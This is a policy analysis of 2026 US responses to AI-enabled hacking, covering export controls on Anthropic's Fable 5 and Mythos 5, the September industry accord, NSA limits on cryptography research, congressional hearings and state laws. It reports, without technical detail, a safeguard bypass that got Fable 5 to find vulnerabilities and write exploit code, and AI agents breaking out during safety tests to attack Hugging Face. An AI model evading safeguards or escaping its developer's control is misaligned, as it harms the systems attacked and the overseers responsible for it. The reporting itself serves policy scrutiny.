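The gap is narrower for general-purpose models, since the best of them are usually good at both biology and programming. Mythos Preview would very likely be covered for its hacking ability, and the order does not prevent officials from asking it about biological viruses during their 30 days. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model for selected partners, as a version of Fable 5 without the strict biological or cyber safeguards, so Anthropic saw both dangers in one system. CAISI can also test a model like Helix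 if the developer agrees. The models most likely to escape review are specialised biological models and general models whose developers have deliberately weakened their hacking skills.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of defenders. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to *Investor and Informant* in the newsletter aicentral. On the evening of June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to say that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration on June 11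 and 12.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. The NSA, which had been using Mythos, was among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

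Lutnick relied on export law. The June 2 order's bar on licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only the order's own section on frontier models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) set out his two legal grounds. One was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

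Both were a stretch. Commerce had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, and three of its opinions saying so were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. The worry that Chinese or Russian spies would use the models is plausible, but the letter also shut out British hospitals and Canadian programmers. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

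### How serious was the bypass?

The letter did not explain the security concern, so Anthropic had to infer it from conversations with officials. The Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. According to Ma (2026), the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the findings said the research had not been aimed at offence.

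Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this particular demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique, because a trick that gets a model to reveal easy flaws might also work on harder code, where Fable 5 has abilities that Haiku 4.5 lacks. Anthropic insisted that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. Officials may have had grounds to disagree, but Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not weigh them. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as a national security emergency.

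### Security or punishment?

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on one company or extreme hawkishness about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic, arguing that the government believed its product was dangerous because the company had said so repeatedly.

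Sacks gave a different account, saying that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the bypass, and that officials gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a choice between fixing the problem and removing the model. He called Amodei "less than cooperative". Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Amazon's motives were mixed because it was Anthropic's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but also sold competing models.

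The way the government lifted the controls fits a security motive better than a purely political one. On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let around 100 American organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. He kept Fable 5 offline for four more days. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but only vetted defenders had access to it, whereas anyone with a credit card, including criminals, could have signed up for Fable 5. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to treat the two models differently. The earlier quarrel may still have made the government quicker to order a shutdown and less prompt in explaining it.

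### The terms of release

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The main technical change was a new filter for dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also more often blocked harmless requests from programmers fixing bugs.

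Anthropic also made several promises about future models:

- It would give the government early access to any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat-intelligence reports before publication.
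- It would set aside staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research and government testing.

Anthropic's promise of early access covers abilities "relevant to national security", which could include biology, while the June 2 order covers only hacking. The promise also has no 30-day limit. Such promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made this one at the end of a shutdown in which it had lost access to its best products while preparing to sell shares to the public.

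Anthropic started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate bypasses. A bypass would score higher if it gave users more than existing tools could, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack, and was easy to find. Amazon's technique would have scored low for what it added to existing tools, if Anthropic's tests were right. An agreed scale might have given Lutnick and Amodei a better basis for their June argument over whether the word "jailbreak" justified a recall.

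On the day of the shutdown, the company had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It repeated the point on June 30 and asked for rules that applied equally to every frontier developer.

### GPT-5.6 and the September accord

OpenAI got similar treatment without a formal directive. On June 26, it announced that it would at first limit three of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at officials' request, called it a short-term step, and said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default, Nextgov reported. No published rule required OpenAI to wait, but Anthropic had just lost two models overnight, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

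The Hugging Face attack two weeks after the limited release came from OpenAI's internal testing, so limiting the release could not have prevented it. The attack influenced the accord that Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed at the White House on September 29. The companies promised to work to ensure that their AI tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Zuckerberg, Musk, and the chief executives of Google and the chip maker Nvidia.

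Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that some of the companies were already doing part of what the accord asked. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk. The text left room for turning the steps into law later, but on the same day Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails.

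Politics probably mattered as much as the summer's incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Fortune (2026) had noted in May that much of Trump's political base wanted AI regulation, while technology billionaires were persuading him to drop it.

### The NSA and encryption research

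By the end of 2026, officials were trying to influence what companies researched as well as what they released. In the second half of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. These weaknesses were different from the lattice cryptography results that Anthropic published on November 30. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

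The statement did not mention a pause in research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), carrying a Reuters story, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its two anonymous sources said Google's work had stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed that the administration had asked for a pause but found it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic's lattice papers are consistent with the report, since a company can publish finished work while new work is on hold.

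According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was considering much more:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI models to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict exports of strong encryption. It would also be awkward for companies that employ many foreign researchers, some of whom might lose access to their own discoveries.

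The NSA has a good reason to want some control, because replacing a widely used encryption method takes years and anyone who learns of a weakness early can exploit it for a long time. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the government should decide who sees what and when.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argued that the effort was bound to fail because foreign companies would do the same research. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates held for cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. In mid-2026, AISI measured a longer gap of four to seven months for hacking, but a six-month pause could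 use up most or all of that lead too. Waiting makes sense if defenders use the time to replace the weak methods, and both companies said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He described the practice as "like a secret regulatory regime" but thought it was smart governance. He did not name the models or his sources, so his report needs confirmation. If he is right, Sacks's prediction in May came true within months, and the review that the June order described as voluntary had become close to a licensing requirement.

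### Is hacking a risk that a deregulatory government can accept?

One explanation for the administration's change of course is that hacking is the easiest AI danger to fit into a programme of deregulation. The threat comes from a foreign adversary, so acting on it looks like national defence. The NSA, CISA and the relevant criminal laws already exist, so the president doesn't need a new regulator or a vote in Congress. The same ability can also be used for defence, so officials can present early access to a model as help for American hospitals and banks. Rules about bias or misinformation have none of these advantages, and Trump's officials had attacked them as censorship.

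The June 2 order fits this account closely. It refers to adversaries and external threats, assigns the work to existing agencies, cites three existing criminal statutes, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of the covered models.

But biological weapons share most of these features. Trump's May 2025 order named China as a country where the US should not fund dangerous virus research. Federal health and security agencies have dealt with biological threats for decades, and making a biological weapon has been a federal crime since 1990. The only clear difference is hacking's defensive use. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software has already done much of the work of fixing it, whereas one that finds a way to make a virus more dangerous has done very little towards a vaccine.

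The industry's resistance also counts against the explanation that hacking is an easy risk for a deregulatory government to accept. A few phone calls stopped even a voluntary review of models' hacking ability on the day of the signing. Sacks and his allies objected to any review of models before release, whatever the subject, though they did not dispute that hacking was a danger. They won a delay and a shorter preview.

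The administration was also willing to act on biological risks, and its measures there were stricter. The Action Plan called for enforceable DNA screening, whereas the June order offered AI developers a voluntary procedure. Neither imposed a binding duty on AI developers. This suggests that Trump's officials cared less about which danger they were addressing than about whom the rules would burden.

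The explanation also doesn't fit the timing well. Hacking already had a foreign adversary, willing agencies, criminal laws and a defensive use in January 2025, yet the administration went more than a year without proposing to review models for it. Then Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, produced models that were much better at hacking. A&O Shearman credits Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, with reshaping the administration's approach. The features of hacking explain why the review put intelligence agencies in charge and gave defenders priority, but Mythos better explains why there was a review at all.

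The export controls on Anthropic were the hardest to reconcile with deregulation. They were compulsory, covered every foreigner and took down a product with hundreds of millions of users. Biden's order never affected an AI company so severely. Trump's officials avoided general rules for developers, but when a particular model alarmed them, they acted within a day and worked out the terms afterwards. They had not publicly shown similar alarm about a model's biological risks, so it is unknown whether they would have been slower to shut one down for that reason.

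## Congressional hearings and bills

Congress held several hearings on AI-enabled hacking between December 2025 and December 2026, but by early December 2026 it had passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models for hacking ability or to report hacks by those models. Members of both parties accepted that the danger was real, but disagreed over whether developers needed new legal duties and whether the Trump administration was weakening the country's defences.

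### Before the hearings

In December 2023, the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on AI. Its topics included how to install AI safely in critical infrastructure and how to defend against cybercriminals, according to *House Hearing on DHS and CISA's Role in Securing AI* (Miller, 2023). The hearing's title, which referred to "Securing Artificial Intelligence", emphasized protecting AI systems rather than attacks that used them.

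In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the largest AI models to guard against four extreme risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They introduced a bill with Senator Maggie Hassan that December, but it expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

### December 2025: Anthropic and Google testify

GTG-1002, the spying campaign that used Claude, prompted a joint hearing of two House Homeland Security subcommittees on December 17, 2025. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for dangerous abilities, called for Congress to give CAISI's voluntary testing of models a legal basis, for the government and AI companies to share signs of misuse faster, and for the industry to get useful models to defenders (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, official transcript, 2026).

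Graham also gave some of the evidence for blaming China, none of which was in Anthropic's original report. The hackers kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks, observed Chinese national holidays and chose targets that China was known to spy on. Working hours may suggest where hackers live but not who employs them, so the choice of targets is better evidence that the state was involved.

Royal Hansen of Google called for industry security standards but not for any particular law. Eddy Zervigon, who runs the security company Quantum XChange, and Michael Coates, an investor who used to lead security at Mozilla, testified alongside him. Coates cited Verizon figures showing that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Attackers could begin mass exploitation of flaws in the US government's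 catalogue in a median of five days. Coates asked for clear regulation, more investment in automated defence, and software contracts that disclose which AI models a product contains.

Republicans focused on China and on cooperation with industry. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said the hearing was "not about slowing innovation". Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma said the campaign showed that complex attacks were now possible with "little to no human interaction". That went further than the evidence, since Graham confirmed in his written testimony that people had approved the key steps.

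Democrats accepted that the threat was real but criticised the president's record. Shri Thanedar of Michigan objected to Trump allowing Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi complained that CISA, the civilian cyber agency, had lost hundreds of employees that year. Both wanted a long extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share data about threats and was due to expire the following month. Graham agreed with Thanedar about the chips, arguing that Chinese developers with enough computing power could train models capable of attacks that would be harder to detect. Anthropic, Graham's employer, would also benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

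The hearing produced no legislative proposals, IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reported.

### June 2026: voluntary or mandatory vetting?

Ogles's subcommittee met again on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on testing models for hacking ability. Ogles said that "the president is right to act" and promised to watch how CISA carried out its part, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez of Illinois, wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them and rejected voluntary pledges. She also objected that the order did nothing to protect people from AI surveillance.

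Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, welcomed the order but asked what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone or sold it to the highest bidder. Some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him that the model found thousands of flaws they hadn't known about. He said a voluntary system left the country "crossing our fingers" that the next developer would behave as well. He suggested that a mandatory review could be as short as the 30 days in the order.

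Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who runs the security company Corridor, preferred the voluntary approach. He thought defenders gained more from wide access than from restrictions, and that open-weight models only a couple of months behind the frontier already gave attackers similar abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that a review would keep dangerous abilities from criminals for long. It doesn't refute Magaziner's argument, because he wanted only a head start for defenders, and even a two-month gap is longer than the review he had in mind.

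The witnesses' other requests had little to do with vetting:

- Cable asked for a multibillion-dollar non-profit programme to rewrite critical open-source software so that whole classes of flaws disappear. He pointed out that developers had fixed only 6 percent of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had reported from Mythos Preview.
- Sandra Joyce, head of threat intelligence at Google, asked for grants to help operators of critical infrastructure. She said that AI was "too important to not regulate", but did not recommend a particular rule.
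- Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which six large AI companies fund. He declined to advocate policies but wanted clearer antitrust guidance. The companies feared that even discussing how to stop foreign rivals from training models on their models' outputs might be illegal.
- Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, asked for limits on government surveillance. He warned that nothing in Trump's order prevented the government from using its early access to collect flaws for spying instead of reporting them.

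Some of the evidence before the subcommittee was weaker than it sounded. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), her written statement, Joyce said Google had seen only one confirmed case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day, the one by criminals that it had announced in May. She expected that others were already in use, but she inferred this from what states were likely to be researching. Meserole told members that the newest models' hacking skills were in line with forecasts more than a year old and should have surprised nobody. Britain's AISI had found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of its trends predicted, so whether the models' skills were surprising depends on which forecast one uses.

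The main disagreement over China was between Congress and the White House. Magaziner said that no expert witness he had asked in more than a year had defended chip sales to China, and that a Republican-led bill to stop them had passed a committee but never reached the House floor. The Republican majority's summary of the hearing, House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), stressed the need to develop and deploy American AI securely and to improve basic security in state and local government.

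### Autumn 2026: after the agents' break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face that summer gave Congress a different problem, because no customer had misused a model. On September 30, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee questioned researchers and legal scholars about rogue agents and developers' liability (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Chris Painter, president of METR, testified that his group had investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Congress was therefore relying on an investigation whose terms OpenAI, the company under investigation, had helped to set. METR could publish some findings, but non-disclosure agreements kept its researchers from discussing others.

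On October 13, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, sent a letter to the White House's AI and science advisers. They asked for measurable federal standards for advanced AI, including security standards for the places where companies train and test models. They wanted the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to serve as federal test sites, and universities and other outside evaluators to take part. This would fill a gap in Trump's June order, which did not cover research models that a company never meant to release.

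The House Oversight Committee held its own hearing, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, on December 2 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2026). Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours regulation, asked Congress to require testing for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked it to enforce existing laws. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology wanted the government to implement an existing incident-reporting law and help organisations that cannot defend themselves. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks urged defenders to let AI detect and contain attacks automatically (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options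 amid growing cyber incidents*).

The parties were further apart than a year earlier. Johnson reported that Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January, when the next Congress begins. Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies could not leave gaps in their own security and then claim that their models were "too strong or unpredictable to control". Republicans were more wary of regulation. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chairs one of the two subcommittees, suggested that private organisations might have to lead on stronger safeguards.

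### Is existing law enough?

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, argued at the December hearing that laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access already apply to people who use AI. He wanted to know where those laws were inadequate "before we start writing new ones". He also doubted that a regulation that takes two or three years to write would still fit the technology when it took effect.

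Chilson traced the summer's hacks to human decisions, since people had built the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the tests. He argued that the law can require those people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they don't. He said the FTC could act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices and which the agency already uses against companies with poor data security.

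The main objection is that each law covers only part of the problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove for most of the 2026 hacks. Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require intent, and could be used against a company that promised the public strict control over its agents and didn't deliver it. But the FTC usually acts after the harm, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. Neither law requires developers to test a model before using it or to report when their agents escape.

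Burlison's point about slow rules is strong against laws that specify technical details, such as which test a model must pass, but much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which would not need rewriting every time models improved. Regulators also need such reports to enforce the laws that Burlison and Chilson prefer, because they cannot investigate break-ins they don't know about.

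Chilson and Plummer were closer in their views than the party split suggests. Chilson accepted that if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks could be the answer. They still disagreed about when a company's precautions should be judged. Under a duty of reasonable care, the company chooses its precautions and a court judges them afterwards, whereas Plummer wanted outsiders to check them first. Plummer's approach is stronger than Chilson's if a single failure could be disastrous, since the company may be unable to pay for the damage, but weaker if regulators cannot tell in advance which precautions work.

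### What the proposals would do

Congress and outside groups had plenty of proposals by December 2026, but few had got far.

| Aim | Main proposals | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Require testing or safety plans | SAFE AI Act | Outline, published November 19, 2026 |
| | Bill for mandatory safety reviews | Blocked on September 29, 2026 |
| | Cantwell and Rounds's federal standards and test sites | Letter to the White House, with no legal force |
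| Require incident reports | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Law since 2022, but its reporting rule was not yet in effect |
| Change criminal liability | Senator Josh Hawley's proposal on agents' hacks | Proposal, not enacted |
| Fund defence | PILLAR Act, for state and local governments; Securing Open Source Software Act | Cable was still urging Congress to pass both in June 2026 |
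| Override state laws | Draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Published in June 2026, not enacted |

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor the SAFE AI Act. According to an outline released by Jacobs's office, the bill would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to do research and development autonomously, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. Violations would carry civil penalties, which would fill the gap in the FTC's powers. The bill for mandatory safety reviews stalled on the same day that Trump and technology executives signed their voluntary accord.

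The 2022 reporting law, a response to ordinary hacking, will require operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about serious attacks on their systems. Leiserson warned that without the law the government would get only scattered information about attacks on private companies. But the law covers organisations that suffer attacks, so it would not clearly oblige a developer to report that its AI agents had attacked someone else. At another hearing, on communications networks, members asked whether operators also needed stronger rules on monitoring and patching, according to Wiley Connect's *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Expanding Threat Landscape*.

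Hawley, a Missouri Republican, suggested updating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. This would directly address the requirement of intent, and his proposal shows that not every Republican thought existing law sufficient. But the agents broke out during safety tests, and a company that could be prosecuted for a testing accident might test less. A law that punished recklessness, such as ignoring repeated alarms, would reduce that risk.

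Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft on the day of the June hearing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state AI laws for three years, and that one safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. At the hearing, Ramirez had argued that Congress should leave state laws alone until it had adequate rules of its own. Companies would find one national standard easier to follow than many state ones, but a weak standard would reduce protection for people in states with stronger laws. Later in June, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described a draft that focused on developers of powerful frontier models and left out most businesses that only use AI, after broader bills had repeatedly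 failed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine developers and their frontier models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

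The word "imminent" makes this standard hard to meet. In June, the Commerce Department had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, exposed flaws weaker models could also find. Officials would have found it very hard to show an imminent billion-dollar risk on that evidence. The standard would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection. But tests of a new model usually show what it could help someone do, and seldom show that anyone is about to do it.

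Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's, by then called the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The draft also let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, though an evaluator hoping for repeat business might still be lenient. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" but, after an angry reaction from safety advocates, said it would revise the bill.

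### How much attention did biology get?

Hearing titles give a rough measure of how much attention Congress gave to cybersecurity compared with biosecurity. The titles of the three main House hearings, the Senate hearing of September 30 and a House Homeland Security hearing scheduled for December 10 all refer to cybersecurity, attacks or encryption, and none mentions biology. The full title of the December 10 hearing, announced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Not If, But When*, includes encryption risks, a sign that the subcommittee quickly took up the autumn's discoveries. This count overstates the difference, however, because it starts from hearings on AI and hacking, and biosecurity often goes to health and science committees.

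Biological weapons came up in only one passage of the transcript of the June hearing, when Ogles warned in his opening statement that models without safeguards could help someone through the hardest steps of building one. No witness mentioned the subject and no member asked about it, although one witness represented a forum of companies that test their models for biological risk.

The hearings on AI security gave clearly more attention to hacking than to biology, but most of the duties that Congress was considering for developers would have covered both. Cantwell and Rounds wanted federal sites to test models for biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and Anthropic's draft applied the same threshold of deaths and damage to a biological weapon as to a cyberattack. Hawley's proposal dealt only with hacking.

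## Cyberattack clauses in state AI laws

While Congress was still debating, California and New York passed laws that require frontier developers to plan for catastrophes and report them. Both laws cover cyberattacks only when a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". They don't cover attacks in which a criminal directs a model step by step, although they do cover a model that gives a person expert help with a biological weapon. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did cover cyberattacks directed by a person.

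### What the clauses require

State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both California bills, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it, and the rewritten version became law in March 2026.

Each text sets a minimum amount of harm and lists the ways a model might contribute to it, and an event has to meet both conditions. Under SB 53, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a small cyberattack is therefore not a catastrophic risk, even if the model acted independently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the two conditions as if either were enough.

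| Text | Minimum harm from a cyberattack | Only critical infrastructure? | Only without human oversight? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | $500 million | Yes | No | Rule out the dangerous ability or add safeguards |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | Yes | No | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 people or $1 billion | No | No | Publish a safety protocol and test results |
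| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | No | Yes | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE, as passed and signed | 100 people or $1 billion | No | Yes | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | No | Yes | As in SB 53, but report within 72 hours |

In the SB 53 and RAISE rows, the number of people includes both the dead and the seriously injured. SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties".

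The duties in the last column differ as much as the definitions. Under SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 has no such ban, so a company could find a serious risk of autonomous attacks, publish a summary of the finding and still release the model, as long as it followed its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to $10 million for the cheapest model it covered.

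### From critical infrastructure to autonomy

SB 1047 included the critical-infrastructure wording by March 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill then covered models that could enable $500 million of damage "through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", if the damage would be significantly harder to cause without the model. Inside Global Tech noted that the bill borrowed concepts from Biden's 2023 executive order. The order's definition of a dangerous model concerned automated attacks on many kinds of target, whereas the bill's clause was limited to critical infrastructure but included help other than automating attacks.

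By June, SB 1047 counted mass casualties as well as financial damage, and damage from several related incidents could be added together. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) defended the bill against claims that it was onerous by arguing that it would block releases only in extreme cases.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four more amended versions between June 20 and August 22. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered an attack only if the model conducted it or provided "precise instructions" for it. The June wording might have covered a model that helped attackers translate phishing emails. The August wording probably excluded such minor help, while still covering a model that told a hacker which commands to type.

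In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which Wiener used as the basis for SB 53.

The new bill initially covered a broader range of cyberattacks than the old one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July 2025 version as covering any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whatever the target. The bill also doubled the damage threshold to $1 billion, which partly offset this breadth because few attacks on ordinary companies cost that much.

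The September version dropped the words "or assist" and extended the condition about human oversight to cyberattacks. In July, a weaker form of that condition had applied only to other crimes. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed narrower definitions among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not identify who wanted this change. In the letters it printed, business groups complained about fines, trade secrets and the focus on large developers. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised it for requiring disclosure instead of technical mandates.

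The committee justified the new definition in terms of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what older tools such as search engines already allow. Newsom's experts had advised legislators to focus on this. The committee reasoned that a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malware and find the vulnerabilities by itself. That is a good reason to cover autonomous attacks but a poor reason to exclude others. A model that writes malware for an unskilled person also adds a danger that a search engine does not, and the September wording no longer covers that case. The law's opening findings still list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use and malfunction.

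New York's RAISE Act arrived at the same wording by a different route. The bill's stated aim was to prevent "automated crime, bioweapons" and other widespread harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), and it never mentioned cyberattacks. The bill covered hacking only as one of the crimes a model might commit by itself. In the version the New York State Senate published in March 2025, such a crime counted if it involved "limited" human intervention. The version both houses passed required "no meaningful human intervention", as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows.

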